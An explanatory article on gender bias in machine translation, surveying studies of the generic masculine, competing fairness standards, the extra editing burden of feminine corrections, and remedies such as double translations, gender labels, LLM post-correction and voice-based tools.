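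The test used 36 groups, mostly occupations. Earlier raters had associated twelve of them with men and twelve with women, and the other twelve were neutral. *Some grammatical rules are more difficult than others* (Gygax, Gabriel and colleagues, 2009) reports that English readers followed the stereotypes. They accepted women more readily among beauticians and men more readily among engineers, with no difference for neutral groups such as neighbours. French and German readers accepted men more often in all three sets, even for groups such as beauticians, which German-speaking raters had estimated to be 11 per cent men. French and German readers also took longer to accept the women, according to *Can grammar be sexist?* (Jarrett, 2008).

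The participants were university students, so ignorance of the rule probably doesn't explain the result. In an older American experiment, which Gygax and colleagues also describe, 84 per cent of college students knew that "his" could refer to anyone. But when the students wrote a story about a character introduced with "he" or "his", only 21 per cent of the stories were about a girl or woman.

The masculine doesn't exclude women completely, though. In another French experiment, participants judged whether a brother or a sister could belong to a group with a masculine name, such as *musiciens*. They said yes to the brother 95 per cent of the time and to the sister 59 per cent, as Gygax, Sato and colleagues (2021) report in *The masculine form in grammatically gendered languages and its multiple interpretations*. When the test also included feminine nouns such as *musiciennes*, the figure for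 the sister fell to 48 per cent. So the more often readers see feminine job titles, the less likely they may be to read the masculine as including women. If that holds in Ukrainian, masculine translations could become more misleading as feminine titles spread, even if the translation system doesn't change.

*Effects of the Generic Masculine and Its Alternatives in Germanophone Countries* (Brohmer, Hofer and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger German experiment, which repeated and extended a study from 2001. Researchers at twelve laboratories asked 2,697 people to name up to three celebrities in each of six categories, such as politicians or singers. People named more women when the question used an inclusive form than when it used the generic masculine. The effect remained after the researchers accounted for how many women people expected to find in each category.

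One challenge comes from preliminary results by Chromý, Preininger and colleagues in *Processing generic masculine forms in typologically different languages*. They measure how fast people read sentences in Czech, German and English, such as one in which the most popular physicians in a hospital are Martina and Samuel. If the masculine noun makes readers think only of men, the name Martina should slow them down. With 409 participants so far, they have found no significant effect in any of the languages.

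The study was also meant to show whether the male bias is stronger in German or Czech. It could be stronger in German, because readers may wonder why the writer didn't use one of the well-known inclusive forms, or in Czech, because Czech marks gender on more kinds of word. The results support neither prediction. But they don't contradict the celebrity experiment, because a sentence can read smoothly and still bring mostly men to mind.

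Most of this evidence concerns plurals, while test sentences like "The doctor finished the work" are about one person. In a German experiment on the singular, people judged sentences such as *Der Lehrer ist meine Schwester* ("The teacher is my sister", with a masculine "teacher"). They found these odd, but less odd than sentences that used the feminine word for "teacher" for somebody's brother. A masculine singular can therefore be understood to some extent as referring to a woman, and more easily than a feminine singular can be understood as referring to a man.

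### Fair shares and accurate shares

Equal shares and workforce shares reflect two different aims, which Deery and Bailey (2022) distinguish in *The Bias Dilemma*. Output is descriptively accurate if it reflects how things are, and normatively correct if it reflects how they ought to be. A camera only has to be accurate, and one that blurred out anything immoral, as Deery and Bailey imagine, would be useless for identifying a robber. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues apply the distinction to translation, using equal shares as the standard for fairness and labour statistics to test what they call predictive accuracy.

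With equal shares, neither gender is the default and past discrimination doesn't set the proportions. The standard is also the same for every language, so nobody has to decide whether French output should match France or Senegal. But half of all midwives would be translated as men, and readers of any one translation would still get a gender that the system had effectively chosen at random.

Equal shares can also hide a real imbalance. Deery and Bailey discuss Google's decision to show more women in image searches for "CEO", at a time when women ran 5 per cent of the 500 largest American companies. Someone looking for evidence of that imbalance would no longer find it in the pictures. (They doubt that search results were accurate to begin with, so they use the case only as an illustration.)

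The case for workforce shares is that the guess is right more often. If 90 per cent of secretaries are women and the system picks genders at random in the same proportion, the chance of being right is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

With equal shares, it is 0.5. For system A, which makes 80 per cent of secretaries masculine, it is only 0.26.

A system that made every secretary a woman would be right 90 per cent of the time, more often than one that matched the workforce. The most accurate strategy is therefore to make every secretary feminine and every plumber masculine, which is the rigid pattern researchers object to in existing systems. Matching the workforce gives up some accuracy so that male secretaries and female plumbers sometimes appear.

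There is also a moral objection. Deery and Bailey quote the philosopher Rima Basu on a place where past discrimination has made skin colour a good indicator of who is a staff member. Basu argues that it is wrong to assume a particular person is staff on that basis, even though the statistics support it. A woman engineer whose biography is translated with masculine forms could make a similar complaint, and the fact that most engineers are men wouldn't answer it.

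"Accurate" is also ambiguous. Deery and Bailey mostly mean accuracy about how people use language, while Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues mean accuracy about who does the job. If French texts usually refer to secretaries in the masculine, system A could be accurate in the first sense and very inaccurate in the second.

In practice, the two aims conflict less often than this suggests. Deery and Bailey's dilemma only arises when output is biased because it is accurate. System A's output is neither fair nor accurate about the workforce, and translating more secretaries as feminine would bring it closer to both standards until half are feminine. Someone has to choose between the standards only beyond that point. The GAMBIT systems' output averaged 93 per cent masculine in countries where men are a little over half of workers, so for most occupations it could improve a lot by both standards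 before they conflict. Plumbers are an exception, because translating them all as masculine is nearly accurate but as far from equal as possible.

### Leaving gender open, or giving both forms

A neutral wording adds nothing that the English didn't contain. It can't be wrong about anyone's gender, including that of people who are neither men nor women, and it removes the need to decide which reference distribution is right. For a single sentence about a stranger, it is probably the most faithful translation.

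Some languages have few ways to leave a person's gender open. In Dutch, the ordinary words for most occupations are neutral. German has nouns made from participles, such as *die Verkaufenden* ("those who sell"), which are neutral in the plural because German articles don't show gender there. The corresponding French nouns are gendered, and Greek has very few neutral options for a single person. In the GAMBIT test, the French and Greek translations kept the gender open in fewer than 15 per cent of cases on average. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues left these neutral translations out of their score because neither equal shares nor labour statistics has a neutral category. If neutral wording were the standard, the same system could pass in Dutch and fail in Greek largely because Greek has fewer neutral forms.

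Readers can also associate a wording more with men even when the dictionary defines it as neutral. Norway's neutral-language policy turned the old masculine nouns into common forms for everyone, much as in Dutch. Two of the researchers behind the 2008 experiment repeated it with Norwegian students, all born after the policy began. The students followed the stereotypes for male and female occupations, as English readers had, but they still leaned towards men for groups with no gender stereotype. The researchers called this an "aftertaste" of the old grammar. In the German celebrity experiment, too, people named fewer women after a neutral wording than after an inclusive one.

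Giving both forms avoids that problem by making women visible. It may also affect which jobs readers feel capable of doing. Gygax and colleagues summarise a French experiment in which 14- and 15-year-olds, both girls and boys, felt more capable of training for a job when its description had both forms, such as *mécanicien/mécanicienne*, than when it had only the masculine.

Giving both the masculine and feminine forms makes a translation longer. A translator can easily fit both into "The doctor finished the work", but the sentence about six people going into a bar has 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations of genders, and hardly anyone would want to read a version that gave both forms for all six people. Naming two forms also leaves out people who are neither men nor women, which is one reason some German writers put an asterisk inside the noun, as in *Student\*in*.

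### Official rules

Governments and academies disagree on this, sometimes even within a single country. According to Gygax and colleagues (2009), Swiss legal documents in German had to use alternatives to the masculine-only form, while the French versions could use neutral or masculine-only forms. In these documents, a system that wrote *Verkäufer* and *vendeurs* for the same group of sales assistants would have broken the German rule but followed the French one.

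Other authorities have accepted alternatives. The Dutch Language Union, the official body for standard Dutch, has recognised gender-neutral pronouns such as *hen* and *die* since 2022, which gives translators an option for English "they". Ukraine's 2019 spelling rules accept feminine job titles, so a masculine noun for a woman is now easier to criticise.

The Académie française stated in 2002 that writing both the masculine and the feminine, as in *les étudiants et les étudiantes*, was "useless" and disrupted normal reading. In 2022 the city of Buenos Aires banned new endings such as *-e*, *-x* and *-@*, as in *niñes* for "children", in schools up to secondary level. Supporters of inclusive language therefore can't simply give a translation system one form to use in every Spanish-speaking or French-speaking country.

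Researchers have tested the Académie's claim about reading. In one French experiment, people read short texts that each mentioned an occupation three times. Forms such as *mécanicien-ne-s* slowed them down at the first mention, but they soon returned to their normal pace. Similarly, *The Gendered Language (R)Evolution* reports that students accepted German nouns with an asterisk as quickly as ordinary masculine and feminine nouns, while other adults were slower at first but improved with practice. Fewer than 3 per cent of participants rejected the asterisk forms as German words. These studies tested short texts and single words, so a long contract full of such forms might still be tiring.

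A rule for civil servants shows that what counts as correct French or German isn't fixed, though it doesn't settle what a translation service should give everyone else. People who design a test to accept only the two traditional forms are therefore taking a position on which forms are correct.

### Who pays for the default

Whatever standard a system follows, somebody has to correct the translations that don't fit. In *What the Harm?*, Savoldi and colleagues (2024) measured this work with 88 people, most of them professional translators. They gave different people the same Google Translate output in Italian, Spanish or German, and had some correct it to refer to a woman and others to refer to a man. Because the starting translation was the same, any consistent difference in the work came from the gender.

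The table shows results for 250 Wikipedia biography sentences per language in which the English didn't state the gender. The second and third columns show how much more work the feminine versions took.

| Target language | Extra time | Extra edits | Sentences changed for a woman | Sentences changed for a man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | +178% | +202% | 243 | 70 |
| Spanish | +81% | +158% | 242 | 93 |
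| German | +334% | +515% | 228 | 40 |

Correcting translations to refer to women instead of men took almost the same extra time in German and Italian. The German sentences took 2 hours 12 minutes to correct for women and 30 minutes for men, a difference of 1 hour 42 minutes. In Italian, the difference was 1 hour 41 minutes. The German translators made fewer changes unrelated to gender, apparently because they thought the output was good. The extra work was therefore a larger share of their total, which is mostly why German looks far worse than Italian in percentage terms. In Spanish, the difference was smaller, at about an hour. In all three languages, nearly every sentence needed changes to refer to a woman.

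The gap was much smaller when the English made the gender clear. In Italian, the feminine versions of these sentences still took 36 per cent more time and 58 per cent more edits than the masculine ones. So most, but not all, of the extra work comes from the default that Google Translate uses when the English doesn't indicate gender.

Savoldi and colleagues also had Italian high-school students correct the ambiguous sentences. The students worked faster than the professionals, but the feminine took them 330 per cent more time, a wider gap than the professionals showed. Because the students mostly changed only the gendered words, their result is a cleaner measure of the default.

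The extra work can also raise the price of a translation, because some agencies pay translators according to how much of a text they change. Under one such scheme, correcting an Italian set of average length (5,629 English words) would cost €202.63 for the feminine version and €177.30 for the masculine one, and the customer would pay the extra 14 per cent. If the agency pays a fixed rate per word, both versions cost €177.30 and the translator does the extra work unpaid. The 14 per cent figure depends on a threshold in the scheme, which sets a higher rate for texts with an edit score above 10. The feminine versions averaged 10.92, so a slightly better machine translation system would have made the prices equal while leaving most of the extra work in place.

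These findings cover one system and texts full of words that show gender, such as biographies and CVs. A user translating a recipe would notice little, but people care how a translation of their biography or CV describes them. The usual automatic scores would not have revealed the size of the problem, because the difference between a system's scores on feminine and masculine versions was only weakly related to the difference in editing work.

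If Google Translate chose genders at random, the work of correcting them would be divided more evenly but not removed. A woman translating her own biography would have to correct about half of the sentences instead of nearly all of them, and a man about half instead of a few. The biography might also switch between masculine and feminine from one sentence to the next.

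## Which remedies work in which languages?

Since December 2018, Google Translate has shown both a masculine and a feminine translation of some texts, so that the user, rather than the system, chooses between them. Other remedies are to avoid gender in the translation, give the system the person's gender in advance, or correct its output afterwards.

If a system writes the correct form once someone supplies the person's gender, its bias came mainly from missing information. If it still writes the masculine form, something it learned in training is probably overriding that information.

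### Offering both forms

Johnson (2018), in *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate*, describes how the feature originally worked for sentences translated from Turkish into English. A program first checked whether the Turkish left a person's gender open. Turkish often drops pronouns, so a list of neutral ones wouldn't have been enough. *Biliyor mu?*, for example, contains no pronoun and can mean "Does she know?" or "Does he know?" Google therefore trained the program on thousands of sentences that people had judged to be neutral or not. Google estimated that about 10 per cent of Turkish queries could have both a masculine and a feminine translation.

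The translation system then produced a feminine, a masculine and a default version. To train it, Google had sorted its paired texts into those with feminine words, those with masculine words and those with neither. It put a marker for the requested gender in front of the source sentence, and the system learned to follow it. The output had the requested gender 99 per cent of the time.

A final check compared the two versions, and users saw both only if they were identical apart from gender. If one had "really" where the other had "actually", users got only the default translation. Because the check was so strict, the feature worked for only about 60 per cent of the sentences that qualified.

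Google changed the method in 2020. Johnson (2020) explains in *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* that the new system translated once, checked whether a neutral phrase had become gendered, and if so, rewrote the result in the other gender. To train the rewriter, Google swapped the gender of the pronouns in a large collection of English sentences. "Her" can become "him" or "his", so a language model picked the more plausible version.

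Johnson counts a translation as biased if it specifies a gender where the source doesn't. By this measure, the new method removed 95 per cent of the bias in translations from Turkish to English, compared with 60 per cent for the old one, and at least 90 per cent in translations from Finnish, Hungarian and Persian. The measure doesn't require a reference distribution, such as the proportion of doctors who are women, because a system that shows both forms doesn't choose between them.

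All four of these language pairs translate into English, where changing a person's gender usually means changing a pronoun or two. In Spanish, changing *el doctor está cansado* ("the doctor is tired") to *la doctora está cansada* means changing the article, noun and adjective, so swapping pronouns would not work. Google used the older three-step method for English to Spanish, its most popular pair.

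### Three people, eight translations

Two versions are enough for a sentence about one person. But "The doctor told the teacher that the lawyer had called" has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 Spanish translations, because Spanish has a masculine and a feminine form for each of the three people. An all-masculine and an all-feminine version would leave out the other six. The table shows how often such a pair would include the right translation if each person were equally likely to be a man or a woman, independently of the others.

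| People of unstated gender | Possible translations | Chance that the pair includes the right one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 50% |
| 3 | 8 | 25% |
| 4 | 16 | 12.5% |

Asking about each person separately is easier, since three questions with two answers each cover all eight translations. The system must then identify which words refer to each person, so that specifying that the lawyer is a woman changes the lawyer's article and noun but not the teacher's.

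Fairslator, a tool that works on top of any translation system, asks the user in this way. In *The past and future of Fairslator*, Měchura (2026) calls the current version a proof of concept and plans to rebuild it. The new version will work out which words refer to the same person and match them between the source and the translation. It will then look for known patterns of unjustified choices, ask the user about them, and rewrite the translation. Professional translators could accept a rewrite with one click, which might save much of the extra editing that feminine translations now require.

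### Which languages have the feature

Published language lists show how much coverage depends on the tool.

| Tool | Language pairs | Date of list |
|---|---|---|
| Google Translate, single words | English into French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish | 2018 |
| Google Translate, sentences | Finnish, Hungarian, Persian and Turkish into English; English into Spanish | 2020 |
| Fairslator | English into Czech, French, German and Irish | 2026 |

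Google may have added languages since 2020. In June 2026, Měchura listed Google, Microsoft, DeepL, Amazon and Apple as companies whose services can rewrite a translation for a different gender or form of address. *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* (Garg and colleagues, 2024) describes the work of Apple's researchers. But the list doesn't give language pairs, and it combines gender with formality. The pages it cites for DeepL and Amazon are about formality, such as the choice between German *du* and *Sie*, so they aren't evidence that either service offers a choice of gender. University researchers have also built separate rewriters for Arabic, Hebrew and Greek.

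Google's sentence feature started mostly with languages where the remedy was easy to build. A rewriter has more words to get right when the target language marks gender more heavily. A translation from Finnish into English has to mark gender in one or two places, while one from English into Ukrainian may have to mark it on the noun, the verb and the adjective.

### Translations without a gender

A neutral translation avoids choosing a gender. Dawkins and colleagues adopt the standard that a translation should state a person's gender if the source does and leave it open otherwise. A system that wrote *la persona* for everyone would fail this standard because it would omit the gender of people whom the source calls "he" or "she".

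GeNTE tests English-to-Italian translation with sentences from real texts, some of which state the person's gender and some of which don't. Each sentence has a gendered and a neutral Italian translation for comparison. Earlier research found that both dedicated translation systems and language models struggled with it. Dawkins and colleagues suggest that the test itself may be hard, since a sentence can contain several words that need to avoid gender and may have no natural neutral version. A later test, mGeNTE, extends the approach to more languages.

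Dawkins and colleagues tried the easier task of translating adjectives in English dialogue. A competent human translator should have little trouble with this, because most of these adjectives have gender-neutral synonyms. Their examples show several ways to avoid marking gender when translating "fit" into Spanish, "nonsensical" into Czech and "cautious" into Icelandic.

| Method | Spanish | Czech | Icelandic |
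|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective with one form for men and women | *fuerte* | *absurdní* | *varkár* |
| Neuter form | none | *nesmyslné* | *varkárt* |
| Different kind of phrase | *en forma* | *nemám smysl* | *á varðbergi* |
| Both endings | *musculos(o/a)* | *nesmysln(ý/á)* | *huglítil(l)* |

The 21 systems, all from 2024, rarely gave more neutral translations when the gender was unknown, and the five exceptions used different methods. Three systems translating into Czech chose more adjectives whose masculine and feminine forms are the same, which raised their neutral share by seven or eight percentage points. In Icelandic, Aya23 gained eight points by using neuter forms and rephrasing, while Claude 3.5 wrote both the masculine and feminine endings, which is strictly a double form rather than a neutral one.

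No system responded when translating into Spanish, the language with the most neutral translations to begin with. Claude 3.5 was able to write both the masculine and feminine endings in Spanish, but did so only occasionally. Grammar limits which neutral wordings are available, but it can't explain why systems didn't use the easy ones. GPT-4o can list alternatives on request, which also suggests that systems can produce more forms than they normally use.

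Neutral wording is a different task when the source text refers to someone who is neither a man nor a woman. Daems, Van Hee and Van Muylem (2026), in *Dutch audience perceptions of human and machine-translated pronouns*, studied Cal, a character in the Netflix series *Sex Education* who uses "they". Of the 19 times "they" was the subject, the human translators used *hen* or *die* 16 times and reworded the sentence the other three times. The translation system ModernMT used the plural *ze* with a plural verb all 19 times, so its translations referred to several people instead of Cal.

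In the second part of the study, 77 people each watched a 90-second scene with one of three sets of subtitles. These viewers found the machine's pronouns the least suitable, but most of them were young and came from the researchers' own networks, so other viewers might react differently. Dutch occupation nouns make neutral translation easy, but the system still needs to recognise that "they" can mean one person.

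### Telling the system who is a woman

Ivanovs and colleagues compared two ways of supplying gender in translations from English to Ukrainian. They put 81 occupations into ten sentence patterns, making 810 sentences. Two patterns were about Anne, two were about Tom, and the other six gave no gender, as in "The doctor called me today" or "Jessie is a nice doctor". They translated all the sentences with OPUS-MT and mBART, two fairly small dedicated translation systems.

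The first remedy added a gender label to the start of the English sentence, as in Google's 2018 method. A script labelled each sentence female, male or neutral based on clues such as "she", "mother" or a first name. The researchers then trained both systems further on 1,287 labelled sentences about occupations.

The second remedy corrected the systems' output without changing the systems themselves. The researchers gave each translation to Lapa, a language model adapted to Ukrainian, along with the gender from the English source. They told it to put the occupation in that gender without changing the sentence's structure.

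Two Ukrainian speakers labelled the gender of all 4,860 translations. The table shows the percentage with the right gender.

| Sentence pattern | System | No remedy | Label | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anne is a … | mBART | 42.0 | 8.6 | 82.7 |
| Anne is a … | OPUS-MT | 13.6 | 19.8 | 79.0 |
| Anne is an experienced … | mBART | 58.0 | 0.0 | 70.4 |
| Anne is an experienced … | OPUS-MT | 37.0 | 4.9 | 58.0 |
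| Tom is a … | mBART | 91.4 | 97.5 | 95.1 |
| Tom is a … | OPUS-MT | 91.4 | 95.1 | 93.8 |
| Tom is a poor … | mBART | 96.3 | 97.5 | 98.8 |
| Tom is a poor … | OPUS-MT | 91.4 | 92.6 | 95.1 |

Average accuracy across both systems and all three conditions was 94.0 and 95.3 per cent for the two Tom patterns, but 40.9 and 38.1 per cent for the two Anne patterns. The Anne averages combine results from two remedies that mostly had opposite effects, so they don't represent the accuracy of either the original systems or the corrected ones.

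### Why the labels failed

Labels made the results worse in three of the four Anne rows. With labels, mBART produced no feminine translations of "Anne is an experienced …". Ivanovs and colleagues suggest that the labels conflicted with what the systems had already learned, and that 1,287 sentences were too few to change it.

Their published examples point to another possible cause. The script labelled "What's her teacher's name?" as female because of the word "her". But "her" refers to someone other than the teacher, and the Ukrainian translation uses the masculine noun for "teacher". A system trained on such pairs learns that a masculine occupation noun can follow a female label. The script's list of male words also included "carpenter" and "soldier", so a stereotype could determine the label before translation began.

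Google's labels did work in translations from Turkish to English, where a pronoun is often the only word that has to change. Ivanovs and colleagues cite earlier research in which labels improved translations from English into Latvian and Lithuanian, including those of sentences about several people of different genders. Both languages have grammatical gender, so the failure in Ukrainian doesn't show that labels are unsuitable for such languages.

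### How far correction helped

Correction helped much more. Lapa changed 112 of about 200 wrongly masculine translations about Anne into feminine ones, but did less well with jobs held mostly by men. For these jobs, 62.9 per cent of mBART's corrected translations about Anne were feminine, and 52.9 per cent of OPUS-MT's. For jobs held mostly by women, the figures were 87.0 and 81.5 per cent.

Missing information can't explain the remaining errors, because the instruction to Lapa gave the gender. These results support the explanation from training data, but they don't show whether Lapa associated some jobs too strongly with men or whether the feminine nouns for those jobs were too rare in its training texts.

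Correction may also work better in some languages than in others. In an English–Spanish experiment that Ivanovs and colleagues cite, GPT-4 fixed 80 per cent of the gender problems but also made unnecessary changes. The 56 per cent figure for Ukrainian came from a different model and a different test, so the gap may have little to do with the languages.

The scoring counted a translation as feminine if it had even one feminine word, so partial corrections passed. One example is *Anna ie dosvidchenoiu naukovtsem* ("Anna is an experienced scientist"), which has a feminine adjective and a masculine noun. This rule probably helps to explain why the original systems did better with "experienced" than without it. In Ukrainian, "Anne is a scientist" has no adjective or past-tense verb, so only the noun can show that Anne is a woman.

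The overall scores make the systems look even better because they count the masculine as correct whenever the English gives no gender. With correction, accuracy rose from 76.4 to 84.6 per cent for OPUS-MT and from 81.8 to 86.9 per cent for mBART. But a system that made everyone masculine would score 80 per cent, since six patterns give no gender and two are about Tom. OPUS-MT without a remedy and both systems with labels scored lower.

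Ivanovs and colleagues also point out that correction raised the share of feminine translations from 15.4 to 22.9 per cent, close to the 20 per cent of test sentences that are about Anne. That match is partly a coincidence, because the accuracy figures imply that more than a third of the feminine translations after correction were about someone else.

### Using the speaker's voice

The written English sentence "I went" doesn't show whether the speaker is a man or a woman, but in Hindi a man uses the verb form *gaya* and a woman uses *gayi*. A recording gives a translation system more information because it includes the speaker's voice.

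Free Press Journal's *IIT Indore Develops AI Tool HGAST To Fix Gender Bias* (2026) describes a tool that uses the speaker's voice to correct gender in translations of English speech into Hindi, Marathi and Gujarati. Chandresh Kumar Maurya of the Indian Institute of Technology Indore led the team that built it. HGAST estimates the speaker's gender from the recording, then examines the sentence structure to find the right verb form. A language model substitutes that form under fixed constraints, and a final check confirms that the meaning and grammar are otherwise unchanged. The translation system needs no further training.

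In Hindi, the tool has to work out what each verb agrees with rather than make every verb feminine when a woman speaks. "I read a book" is *maine kitāb paṛhī* whether a man or a woman says it, because the verb agrees with *kitāb* ("book"), which is feminine. For Ukrainian past-tense verbs, the tool can use the subject's gender.

According to Rediff's *IIT Indore Develops AI Tool To Correct Gender Bias* (2026), accuracy for female speakers was up to 98.88 per cent in Hindi and 100 per cent in Marathi. These are the best results after correction, so they don't show how much the tool contributed. They also don't show whether it leaves men's sentences unchanged. A speaker's voice doesn't indicate the gender of other people she mentions, such as a doctor.

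Bansal, Joshi and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft changed the training data instead. In *Addressing speaker gender bias in large scale speech translation systems*, they explain that speech systems often learn from text systems' translations and so pick up their masculine bias. They used language models to correct these translations to match the speaker's gender, then trained a speech system on the result. Its translations for female speakers improved by 70 percentage points on a standard test. This supports the training-data explanation more directly than a correction tool does, because the corrected examples changed the system's own translations.

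Both methods assume that a voice reveals a person's gender. Conti, Fucci and colleagues warn in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* that relying on vocal characteristics can misgender speakers, just as a masculine default can. The user's answer is a safer source than the voice, and one version of Bansal and colleagues' system can take the speaker's gender from the user or avoid inferring it from the voice.

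Written text needs other remedies, even when the English states the gender. *Cultural Fidelity in English-to-Hindi Translation* (2026) tests reranking, which means producing several translations and choosing the best. Choosing by general quality barely changed gender accuracy, since a fluent Hindi sentence can still lose the gender stated in the English. Choosing only by whether the translation preserved gender worked better, but accuracy on the target sentences reached only 29.2 per cent for a GPT model and 31.7 per cent for Sarvam, an Indian model. Reranking can't help if none of the candidates has the right form. OPUS-MT, for example, never produced a feminine form in 128 translations of the sentence about the mechanic whose gender is unstated.

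### When nobody supplies the gender

Asking the user for a person's gender works in every target language. If the user says that the doctor is a woman, the correct translation is *la doctora* in Spanish, *likarka* in Ukrainian and *i giatros* in Greek, whatever share of doctors in each country are women. The languages differ only in how many words must change and how familiar the feminine forms are. Labels, corrections and double forms therefore deal with the choice of gender that the grammar requires, provided that the system can produce the right form once the gender is specified.

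Rebalancing is meant to improve the system's guess when nobody answers. Ivanovs and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Saunders and Byrne, who further trained a translation system on a small set of sentences with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, without lowering its general translation scores. The method uses equal shares as the standard regardless of each country's workforce. In Latvian, it would aim for half of doctors to be women, although women make up nearly three-quarters of doctors in the local workforce.

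Even perfectly chosen training sentences may not produce the intended shares of women and men, because a system that always picks the more likely form will still give every doctor the same gender. To get half or three-quarters women in the output, developers would also have to change how the system chooses between the forms. Prompts that ask for balance can also miss the intended shares, and in the story experiment they mostly overshot the local survey's figures.

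A developer could set a different target for each language, such as Latvia's workforce for Latvian and Greece's for Greek, but would still have to choose a country for Spanish.
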